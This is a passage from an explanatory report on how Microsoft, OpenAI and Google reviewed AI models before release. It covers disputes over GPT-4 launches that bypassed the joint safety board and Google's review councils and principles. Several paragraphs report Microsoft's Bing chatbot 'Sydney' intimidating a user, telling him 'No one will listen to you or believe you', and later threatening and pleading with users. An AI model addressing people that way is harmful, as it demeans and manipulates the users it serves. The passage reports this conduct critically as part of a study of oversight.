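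The two companies also shared a view of how to handle risk. Kevin Scott, the Microsoft executive most responsible for the partnership, believed in releasing imperfect AI gradually and learning from the public's reaction. When Microsoft tested OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 during the pandemic, it often answered prompts about covid-19 with pictures of empty store shelves. Some employees feared that these pictures would add to economic panic, while others thought the worry was silly. Scott and Bird released the tool to a limited audience and decided from the response that no fix was necessary. This approach is sensible when the possible harm is small, but it works badly for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because the reviewers would discover their mistake only through the harm itself. A second reviewer who shares the developer's assumptions is less likely to notice that difference.

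The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 showed that Microsoft's influence came from its funding. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and gave Microsoft less than half an hour's warning. Microsoft had pledged billions of dollars that it had not yet handed over, and its executives discussed using this money as leverage to get Altman reinstated and the partnership back to normal. Microsoft could also have used it to enforce a safety objection.

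### After the October 2025 restructuring

The board had become hard to find in the companies' public documents well before they restructured their partnership. In Microsoft's May 2024 report, a passage on its collaboration with OpenAI lists OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as the foundations of safe deployment. The passage doesn't mention the joint board, which Microsoft had described to the British government seven months earlier.

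In July 2024 Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board of directors, The Verge reported. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, partly to improve collaboration on safety. Microsoft would hear about OpenAI's plans there alongside Apple and several investment firms, a much smaller role than reviewing a model before release.

Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI in September. The three-sentence joint statement referred to a "shared commitment to safety" but did not mention the DSB. The final agreement, in October, allowed OpenAI to complete its restructuring. Nolan (2025) wrote in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. Neither company seems to have said whether the board survived the deal, and it may have lapsed earlier or may still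 meet.

Microsoft and OpenAI have not announced a joint successor to the Deployment Safety Board, but each company now has its own reviewers. In 2024, a committee of OpenAI directors gained the power to delay launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Staff on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group make recommendations to management. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has since added Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on catastrophic AI risks, to its board. The foundation says his appointment builds on the governance structure created in October 2025.

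Microsoft's own release process received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. Senior experts read each team's tests and can add requirements before launch. For the voice feature in its Copilot assistant, Microsoft had internal and external testers attack OpenAI's GPT-4o model directly, and then the finished product, with and without its extra safeguards. The product team then blocked any output that differed too much from the available voices, so that the assistant could not imitate a real person. The joint board had promised this kind of second check, although this one came after OpenAI had released the model.

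Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to OpenAI's models only through its rule on retraining other developers' models. If the developer has not disclosed how much computing the original model's training took, the rule applies once the retraining uses a third of 10^25 operations, which is an enormous amount. An OpenAI model that Microsoft offers unchanged on Azure would not meet that condition, though it would still go through the ordinary release process. Microsoft can decline to sell such a model, but it no longer has any publicly documented role in OpenAI's decision to release one.

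## Disputes over whether GPT-4 releases had the board's approval

Most public evidence about how the Deployment Safety Board worked comes from people who say that Microsoft or OpenAI avoided it or tried to. Their accounts concern a test of Bing in India in late 2022, several new features for GPT-4, and the later model GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence includes sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reporting by journalists who interviewed insiders or read internal documents, and statements from company spokespeople, one of whom issued a denial that Microsoft later contradicted. The accounts involve two boards, the joint safety board and OpenAI's board of directors.

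### The Bing test in India

On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chat feature it was testing in its Bing search engine. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Notes from Bing Chat* that the complaint came a week before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2023) published parts of the conversation, in which the chatbot wrote to the user, Gupta, "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this a "futile and desperate attempt".

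The complaint attracted little notice until February 2023, when Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in the United States and users there had similar conversations. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping company Nomic, then found the old post and concluded that Microsoft had used the chatbot experimentally in India and Indonesia. Fortune also quoted Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, asking whether Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and had gone ahead anyway, pushing Google to abandon its own caution. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had just told a New York Times columnist that such behavior would be "impossible to discover in the lab". By then, at least one user in India had already reported it to Microsoft.

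It is less certain that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Microsoft told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models" and that testing had begun more than a year before (*Beta Busted*). OpenAI finished training GPT-4 only in August 2022, so the first versions of Sydney must have used a different model. The complaint shows that Microsoft had an early warning about the chatbot's behavior, but not that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached the public.

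Daniel Kokotajlo made that more serious claim to The New York Times in June 2024, two months after resigning from OpenAI, which he had joined as a governance researcher in 2022. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing in the Indian test contained GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. The safety board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, but then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

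Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him. He also had reason to draw attention to a failure of review, because he was campaigning for stronger whistleblower protections and put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. But he probably wasn't motivated by money, since he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI even though he stood to lose shares worth about $1.7 million.

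Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied the claim, saying that the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model and that Microsoft first released GPT-4-based technology in early 2023. The denial somewhat weakened Kokotajlo's case. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the Bing allegation as his only specific complaint in the Times story and noted that Microsoft denied it.

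Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, though accounts differ on when it confirmed this. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the confirmation after April 7, 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If that is right, the denial stood for almost two years. Reporters had treated the test as fact well before then. A March 2025 Wall Street Journal account, as summarized by Windows Central, described Microsoft testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the safety board.

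Shaw may have believed his denial, since a spokesperson depends on what product teams report. But anyone who trusted it over Kokotajlo's secondhand account in 2024 would have been wrong about which model Microsoft had tested.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India bypassed the safety board, according to CryptoRank. She did not think the model had posed a major risk, but she worried about the precedent because companies would need reliable safety procedures as their models became more powerful.

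There is a good argument for her view. Part of the safety board's job was to find out what a new model could do, so nobody could be sure the risk was small until the review was over. A company that skips the review because a model seems harmless has already made the judgment it set up the board to make. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the harm was larger than Campbell allowed. He argued in *OpenAI #12* that the test's results entered the training data of later models and plausibly affected them permanently. This is hard to establish, and most of the famous Sydney conversations date from the February launch, not the Indian test.

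Microsoft could still argue that the test did not need approval. Search companies routinely test changes on a small share of their users, and a Bing manager may have seen the Indian test as another such experiment. But according to Microsoft's 2023 description, the joint rules required a review before a model's first release or its use in a product, which makes this argument difficult because people outside both companies were using the model. That description dates from about a year after the test, however, and neither company appears to have published the rules as they stood in 2022. Microsoft very likely bypassed the safety board in India, but it is less clear whether the people who ran the test knew they were doing so.

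### What OpenAI's directors heard about India

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and then an OpenAI director, learned of the test by chance. According to a New Yorker report by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took her aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

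The sources disagree about Altman's part in the test. Mowshowitz, summarizing the Journal's account, wrote that Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead. Madhyamam Online reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft proceeded anyway, and that OpenAI's leadership did not know at the time. If the leadership did not know, either someone below it gave the advice or the article confused the Indian test with the later Bing launch. The New Yorker passage implies that Altman knew of the test by the time of the meeting, but it does not show that he knew beforehand. The evidence that he failed to tell the directors is therefore better than the evidence that he gave permission.

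The chief executive's silence mattered because the directors had few other ways of finding out. Microsoft ran the test, the safety board took no public action, and the directors depended on him to tell them about both. In this case, they found out because an employee happened to tell them.

### OpenAI's warning before the Bing launch

OpenAI had also urged caution before the wider launch of Bing Chat in February 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported the warning that June, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* compared the warning with the chatbot's behavior after the launch, when it soon began telling people that it wanted to be human.

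Microsoft had therefore heard about the problem from at least two sources, its partner and a user in India. It had also run its own tests before the launch, and it told Futurism that lessons from testing Sydney had informed its work on the new Bing. Microsoft meant the statement to reassure people, but it also makes it harder to argue that the February conversations surprised the company.

The launch differs from the Indian test because Microsoft says that reviewers approved it. Shaw told the Times that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved the GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released in early 2023. Kokotajlo's statement that the safety board did nothing to stop the wider release is consistent with this. If both men are right, the launch neither bypassed nor overrode the reviewers, and they approved a chatbot that began threatening and pleading with its users within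 days. OpenAI's warning would make the launch an override only if it came from reviewers acting in that role, but the press accounts attribute it to OpenAI as a company.

Shaw's mention of a predecessor fits Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint procedures dated from 2021. If those procedures already applied in late 2022, Microsoft would have had to follow them in India even if no body was yet called the Deployment Safety Board.

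### The GPT-4 features that Altman said were approved

In the winter of 2022, around the time of the Indian test, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who works on AI policy, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reported this in a book about Altman, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarized an excerpt.

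This account comes from journalism based on insiders' recollections. If it is accurate, Altman's assurance was false, but he may not have known that. Someone on his staff might have told him that the approvals were complete when two were only expected. A chief executive preparing for a board meeting receives many such updates and checks few of them. The directors came to favor a less charitable explanation because they believed they had seen the same thing on other occasions.

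Toner described some of those occasions in a 2024 podcast interview. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported Toner's statement that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. In a video deposition that jurors watched at the Musk trial, McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she listed resistance to oversight among their concerns, according to Piedmont Exedra. Her testimony supports the general complaint about Altman's candor but doesn't independently establish what he said about the three features.

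The effect on users depends on whether OpenAI released the other two features without a review. If it did, it bypassed the safety board. If it held them back until the reviewers had finished, the review worked and only the directors were harmed, because they had judged GPT-4 on the basis of a false report. Either way, Toner's request for documents was a more reliable check than Altman's briefing, because a director who asked for the safety board's paperwork could see what the reviewers had approved.

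Even a genuine approval may not have meant much at first. In her deposition, Toner compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, because there was no clear-cut way to test their safety. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Her account is one of the few sworn descriptions of how well the safety board worked, and she wanted stronger oversight. It suggests that the early reviews were rather improvised and may have missed problems in approved features.

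### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on November 6, 2023. Capability thresholds determined when the safety board had to review a model, so it was reasonable to ask whether a new version of a model it had already reviewed needed another review. A cheaper model with the same abilities might not cross any new threshold. But small changes in training can alter how a model behaves, and a lower price can lead many more people to use it, including people who want to misuse it.

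Mira Murati testified under oath that, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. The jury watched her video deposition in May 2026 (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

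Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and later became chief strategy officer. She testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

Peters identified the model only as one of OpenAI's GPT models. The model's name comes from the October 2025 deposition of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, by lawyers for Musk and OpenAI. In 2023, some of Sutskever's fellow directors had asked him to write a memo about Altman's conduct. The 52-page memo helped persuade them to dismiss Altman that November. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB." In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called this "the Turbo matter" and asked how Sutskever knew about it.

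Sutskever's answers weakened the memo considerably. All the screenshots in that part had come from Murati, and he had believed what she told him. He had never asked Kwon about it. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and he had come to realize that he didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He said he had not since learned facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

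The memo repeats Murati's account, so the memo, the press stories about it and her testimony should count as one source. Hagey's reporting may offer some independent support. According to Mowshowitz's summary of it, OpenAI's head lawyer denied telling Altman that the model could skip the review.

Murati's testimony is the best evidence on this episode because she took part in both conversations and made the decision that followed. She now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her an interest in damaging OpenAI's reputation. However, she did not side with the directors who dismissed Altman, and said their decision had put the company at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She described her criticism of Altman as entirely about management. Her words about Kwon also leave room for a misunderstanding. If Kwon had told Altman the rules were unclear, and Altman heard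 this as permission, his statement to Murati would have been wrong but not a deliberate lie.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a more damaging version, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

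Schizer's job was to assume that Molo's facts were true and comment on what they would mean, not to give evidence for them. Murati's direct, sworn account is that GPT-4 Turbo had a review, which contradicts one of those facts. She said that she sent the model to the safety board. Mowshowitz agrees with Molo on this point, at least in passing, when he calls a decision not to use the safety board "not crazy". Both versions could be correct if the review took place after the release, but Molo's contention does not establish that.

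On that account, the safety board nearly didn't see the model at all. The review went ahead because Murati was senior enough to question Altman's statement and get an answer from the company's top lawyer. A product manager who heard from Altman that the lawyers had cleared a model would have had much less reason to check and more to lose by doing so.

### How Altman and OpenAI responded

OpenAI's lawyers focused on the quality of the evidence. Besides asking about GPT-4 Turbo, Eddy got Sutskever to say that he had not thought to speak to several of the people named in his memo. Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and that the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced. These answers give reason to doubt the memo, but they don't address what Altman told Murati or why Toner found one approval instead of three.

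Altman testified in May 2026. Much of his testimony reportedly concerned Musk, who he said had wanted to profit from OpenAI and to control it, through either a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. During cross-examination, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, Axios reported. When The Verge had earlier asked Altman why the directors lost trust in him, he said it was a better question for them. In response to Kokotajlo's group in 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

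OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. His motive is a good reason to be careful with his lawyers' version of events, but a weaker reason to doubt the testimony of Murati or Campbell, who were not plaintiffs.

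The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission and whether Microsoft had helped, so no verdict on those claims could settle whether a particular model had passed review. Microsoft's lawyers also did not dwell on the company's part in these events. Lopatto noticed that when they questioned witnesses, they usually asked some form of "And Microsoft wasn't there?" This was a sensible defense, but it did little to show who at Bing had decided to start the Indian test.

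After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's new directors hired a law firm to investigate his dismissal. The firm could interview employees and request internal records, so it might have been able to settle some of these disputes, but OpenAI published no full report of its findings. Mowshowitz, drawing on The New Yorker, described the inquiry as a narrow search for criminal conduct and noted a dispute over whether all the directors who joined later had received even an oral briefing on it. Farrow and Marantz examined Sutskever's memos and notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive. They found an accumulation of alleged deceptions, including some about safety requirements, each of which might have seemed minor alone, but wrote that neither collection contained a "smoking gun".

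## Google's AI Principles reviews and Advanced Technology Review Council

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to supply the Pentagon with AI expertise for analyzing drone footage. Google decided not to continue the work, and in June it published its AI Principles, a statement of what it would and would not build. ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* describes the principles as a result of the backlash, as 9to5Google had done in 2018, but Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* dates the start of work on an "ethical charter" to 2017. Both accounts may be right, since the protest could have sped up work on a document that Google was already drafting.

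The principles set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The ban on harmful technologies had a large exception for cases where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons ban had no such exception, but it covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Reviewers could have argued either way about software that labels objects in drone footage, which does not itself injure anyone but may help someone choose a target. Google also warned that the list might evolve.

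After working with the principles for more than two years, Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies, wrote that they "rarely give us direct answers". Google set up its reviews to interpret the principles.

### The three tiers

The original process had three tiers: the Responsible Innovation team, senior experts and a council of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). The team began in 2018 with about six full-time employees. The ATRC was unrelated to the similarly named outside panel that *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced and Google soon closed.

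By 2021 hundreds of employees took part in the reviews, and Google had redrawn the tiers:

- Product teams formed the lowest tier, with their own specialists in privacy, user experience and safety.
- The middle tier contained the Responsible Innovation team and separate committees for parts of the business, including cloud services, hardware and health. The Health Ethics Committee, created in 2020, had members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law and business.
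- The ATRC remained at the top. It took escalated cases and set policies that applied to several product areas.

A review could end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. When a new application might affect several product areas, the ATRC made the final decision, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (2022). Its rulings were therefore binding on product teams. At OpenAI, executives can override a group of staff who advise them. Such an override was unlikely at Google because the executives who could reject a recommendation were themselves the top reviewers.

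The system was weaker in how it selected projects for review. Google wrote in 2022 that a team "can request" a review before launch, which suggests that many teams had a choice. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told Tech Brew (2022) that the teams behind YouTube and Safe Search, which hear from customers when something goes wrong, sought ethics reviews. He considered them exceptions, although he thought Google was heading in the right direction overall. By the end of 2023, Google was reviewing all generative AI projects, which closed much of this gap for its most important new products.

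### Who sat on the council

Google did not name the council's members when it described the process in 2018 or in its 2021 report, which calls the ATRC a "rotating committee" of senior product, research and business executives. According to the Reuters story on ethics committees, which Claims Journal (2021) also carried, the council consisted of more than a dozen top executives and engineers. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, were reportedly members.

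If those reports are right, both men had useful knowledge and a stake in the outcome. Dean's researchers built many of the models that the council judged, and Walker was responsible for relations with governments, some of which buy Google's services. Almost any senior executive at Google would have a similar conflict, along with similarly useful knowledge. A council like this can enforce a refusal, but its members have less reason than outsiders to refuse.

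Because the membership rotated, a team could face different reviewers from those who had decided a similar case. Precedents made the results more consistent. Google's one-page summary of the review process gives a decision on face recognition as its example of a precedent.

### Faces and emotions

Google Cloud's own product reviewers proposed withholding a general-purpose face-recognition service. In 2018 the ATRC affirmed the proposal, despite the potential business, and advised Cloud to work on narrow uses instead. However, no public evidence suggests that any executive wanted the service enough to fight for it.

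Cloud followed the council's advice with a tool called Celebrity Recognition. It spent several years on the tool, consulted people inside and outside the company, and obtained the ATRC's approval before releasing what Google describes as a "highly constrained" product. A broadcaster can use it to identify an actor in a scene, but unlike the withheld service, it is of little use to police trying to identify strangers at a protest. The 2018 ruling had not ruled out such a tool, because it objected to general-purpose face recognition, not to all face recognition.

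In 2020 the council held back new services intended to read people's feelings. Jen Gennai, who founded and led the Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that one reason was that different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The ruling also affected a photo-analysis tool that Google Cloud already sold. The next year Cloud's product committee, known inside the company as Iced Tea, blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that Cloud had planned to add to the tool. It also put the four emotions the tool had offered since 2015 (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise) back under review, and was considering a replacement that would report a frown or a smile without inferring what the person felt.

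Here a decision by the top council changed what a lower committee did, as a precedent should. However, the committee blocked the 13 new emotions before any customer had them, while the original four stayed under review after six years on the market. The original four would be much harder to withdraw than the new ones were to block, because customers already used them.

Google Cloud refused a similar request from a customer who wanted to monitor calls to its support centers and judge callers' stress by their breathing and tone of voice. Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI work, told Fortune (2022) that the danger of racial or ethnic bias was too great.

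### The credit-scoring refusals

Google's reviewers had worried about credit scoring since 2017. A system that predicts whether someone will repay a loan learns from past lending, so if lenders treated Black applicants unfairly, the system may learn to do the same. In 2019 Google Cloud's product committee rejected a creditworthiness product because the technology and data of the time could put women and minorities at a disadvantage. The committee reviewed the idea again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

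Customers kept asking for custom versions, and a separate deals committee, nicknamed Lemonaid, reviewed these requests. It turned down three in about a year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. In September 2020 another financial firm asked for help deciding whom to lend to. Cloud already sold AI tools to large banks and expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. After weeks of discussion, the committee voted unanimously in October to refuse, and adopted a policy of declining all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could deal with the risk of bias. The policy was still in force when Google published its 2021 report.

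This is the best public evidence that Google's reviewers restrained the company. There was a real customer, the potential revenue was large, and the committee's decision also covered future deals.

The account comes from Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both Cloud committees. She said her counterpart in sales had also been eager for a general ruling, which makes the refusal look less contentious. A clear ban can be more convenient for salespeople than a series of separate refusals, because it keeps them from spending weeks on deals that reviewers then reject. The committee also told the sales team that Cloud hoped to develop credit products someday. The episode shows that reviewers could turn down revenue, but not what would have happened if the sales department had fought them.

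The sources differ on who made the decision. Reuters described a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Google's 2021 report, published within months of the Reuters story, described the deal committee as four senior executives who all had to agree, with escalation when needed. Google may have changed the committee after the October vote, or the larger group may have advised the four. Under the unanimity rule, a single executive could block a refusal as easily as an approval and send the case upward.

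### Language models and pictures of people

In 2021 the ATRC considered large language models and ruled that research could continue cautiously but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. This was an early form of model review because the type of technology triggered the check, whatever the intended use. LaMDA, a conversational language model, had gone through eleven reviews by late 2022, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Some of them concerned AI Test Kitchen, a site where people outside Google could try experimental applications. The system faced a much harder test in 2023, when Google launched the chatbot Bard despite reported objections from its reviewers.

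According to Google, the reviewers of Imagen and Parti, two models that generate images from text, saw that realistic images of people could be used for deepfakes, pornography or harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, especially because similar models from other companies had no such limit.

Researchers then looked for a narrower safeguard. They generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software was good at picking out the photorealistic ones, so Google began to allow people in the pictures as long as no face looked like a photograph. This restriction reduced the risk of deepfakes but did not address stereotypes. In early tests, Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match occupations to Western ideas about gender. Google decided not to release it to the public in 2022.

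A year later Google reached a different decision on photorealistic people. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) describes how reviewers weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators who need high-quality pictures, and agreed to release the technology with strict testing and filters. Better safeguards may justify the change. Competition may also have contributed, since employees had already compared Google's models unfavorably with those of other companies. Either way, Google's precedents were less firm than the comparison with case law suggests.

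### How many reviews Google carried out

Google's published figures don't form a consistent series:

| Period | Reviews reported by Google |
|---|---|
| June to December 2018 | More than 100 |
| 2019 to mid-2022 | "Thousands" |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" |
| 2023 | More than 500, more than twice the 2022 number |

If the 2023 total was only a little above 500, the 2022 total was about 250 or lower. At that rate, Google would have completed fewer than 1,000 reviews between 2019 and mid-2022, not thousands. The larger figure probably also includes work such as informal consultations or cases decided by the Cloud and health committees. The increase in 2023 is easier to explain because most of that year's reviews concerned adding generative AI to products.

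The counts are also a poor measure of how strict the reviewers were. In 2018 Google reported that most cases complied with the principles and that it had held back a small number. It changed others, including research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading, whose researchers had to explain how it could help people with disabilities and where the model fell short. In 2022 most reviews ended in approval on the condition that the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. A common requirement was to publish a model card or data card, a document that describes what a system does and how well it performs. The number of reviews with this requirement rose by 68% in a year. These documents are useful to outsiders, but writing one is a much smaller burden on a product team than postponing a launch.

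### Moving and splitting the Responsible Innovation team

Google changed the reviewers' reporting line several times. In 2022 it enlarged the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google said this would centralize oversight across its products and called the move a sign of maturity. In 2023 it began to merge the reviews into enterprise risk management, its general system for tracking threats to the business. It cited the growing number of reviews and the new rules governments were preparing, including the EU's AI Act.

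A compliance department has advantages for this work because product managers are used to obeying it and it does not depend on a product's sales. But its usual job is to check whether the company is following rules. The people behind the credit-scoring refusals were willing to reject a product that no law clearly prohibited.

In early 2024 Google split the Responsible Innovation team. That April, chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that unnamed "other responsibility teams" had recently moved into the central Trust and Safety department. The responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Pichai's reasons were that researchers should be close to where models are built, that each level of the company needed clearer accountability, and that Trust and Safety was investing more in testing. Google's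 *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) repeated these reasons in May and noted that some product areas, such as Cloud, had their own launch reviews.

There is a good reason to move review staff closer to the model builders: reviewers who first see a product shortly before launch can change very little. But staff who join a laboratory become part of the organization whose launches they may need to delay. Pichai presented the wider reorganization as a way to simplify decisions and improve "velocity", while reviewers often have to slow a product down.

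The same memo told employees that Google was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google had adopted its AI Principles after a similar dispute, in which thousands of employees protested Project Maven.

Critics had doubted the independence of Google's ethics staff well before the split. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI research group, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Google then promised clearer rules for reviewing research on "sensitive topics", such as bias in its own products. In its 2021 report, Google said it had made its research reviews more consistent and transparent. Two former employees, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, told Tech Brew in 2022 that they had not seen much progress on the company's other goals for its ethics work. Research review is separate from product review, but reviewers in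 both need to be able to object without risking their jobs.

The reporting line changed again in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that about 90 AI responsibility staff would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models, including cybersecurity threats. The move is hard to reconcile with Pichai's reasoning in 2024 that responsibility staff should be closer to the people building the models.

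### The end of the weapons and surveillance pledge

In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and the four bans with three broad principles. *Google AI Principles*, on principles.design, reproduces them under the headings of bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The dropped bans had covered applications including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

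Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gives the company's reasons. Laurie Richardson, vice president for Trust and Safety, wrote in it that since 2018 AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that international bodies, other companies and universities had produced their own frameworks. She added that the new principles reflected what Google was learning.

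Google could have kept a rule against selling any model for use in a weapon, because the old bans applied to uses as well as to models. The point about general-purpose technology has some merit, since a model that can write a poem or plan a raid has no "principal purpose", but customers still use models for particular purposes.

The 2025 change altered what reviewers have to prove. Previously, a reviewer who objected to a targeting system could point to a published ban, and an executive who wanted the sale had to explain why the ban didn't apply. The new test is whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. An executive can answer almost any objection by giving more weight to the benefits, and people disagree widely about how much weight national security deserves.

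In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team was testing a method for applying the surveillance ban, developed with Business for Social Responsibility, which advises companies on human rights. Reviewers asked what a system would monitor, who would use it, and which safeguards could limit the harm, such as a contract requiring the customer to blur faces. Any acceptable use had to be legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. Google applied the method to a fairly easy case, Dynamic World, a satellite-based map of how people use land. Reviewers can still ask the same questions, but they no longer have the published promise to back up their answers.

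The strongest objections came after Google signed a new agreement with the Pentagon. On May 1, 2026, the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In June, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned over the company's military contracts. In October, the BBC spoke to several workers who had left or were about to leave Google DeepMind, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

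Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, accuses powerful people and institutions of abandoning their ethical promises under pressure. While at the company, he lobbied senior managers, including Jeff Dean, to stop the deal, and proposed his own framework, which he says was never evaluated. He also objects to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the AI Principles "haven't changed". The published text had changed, so the statement is defensible only if Hassabis meant the values behind the principles or the period since February 2025.

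Turner is a critic describing a dispute he lost, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Still, his account raises the question of whether any review council examined the Pentagon agreement before Google signed it. Google could answer this but does not appear to have done so.

### What remains of the ATRC

Google described the ATRC as active in 2022, but its May 2024 account of how it governs AI does not mention the council. The February 2025 report assigns launch decisions to "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" but does not identify them. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* summarized a later report that described oversight as "multilayered". Google DeepMind has its own model review process, and an AGI Futures Council now considers some longer-term questions, so they may have taken over part of the ATRC's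 work.

The ATRC may also still exist under another name or meet without publicity. If so, it has probably lost one of its best-known reported members, because Dean left Google in the August 2026 reorganization (SiliconANGLE, *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves*, 2026). It is also unclear whether the council's rulings on face recognition and emotion still bind Google's product teams.

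## Google's 2023 launch of Bard and its reviewers' objections

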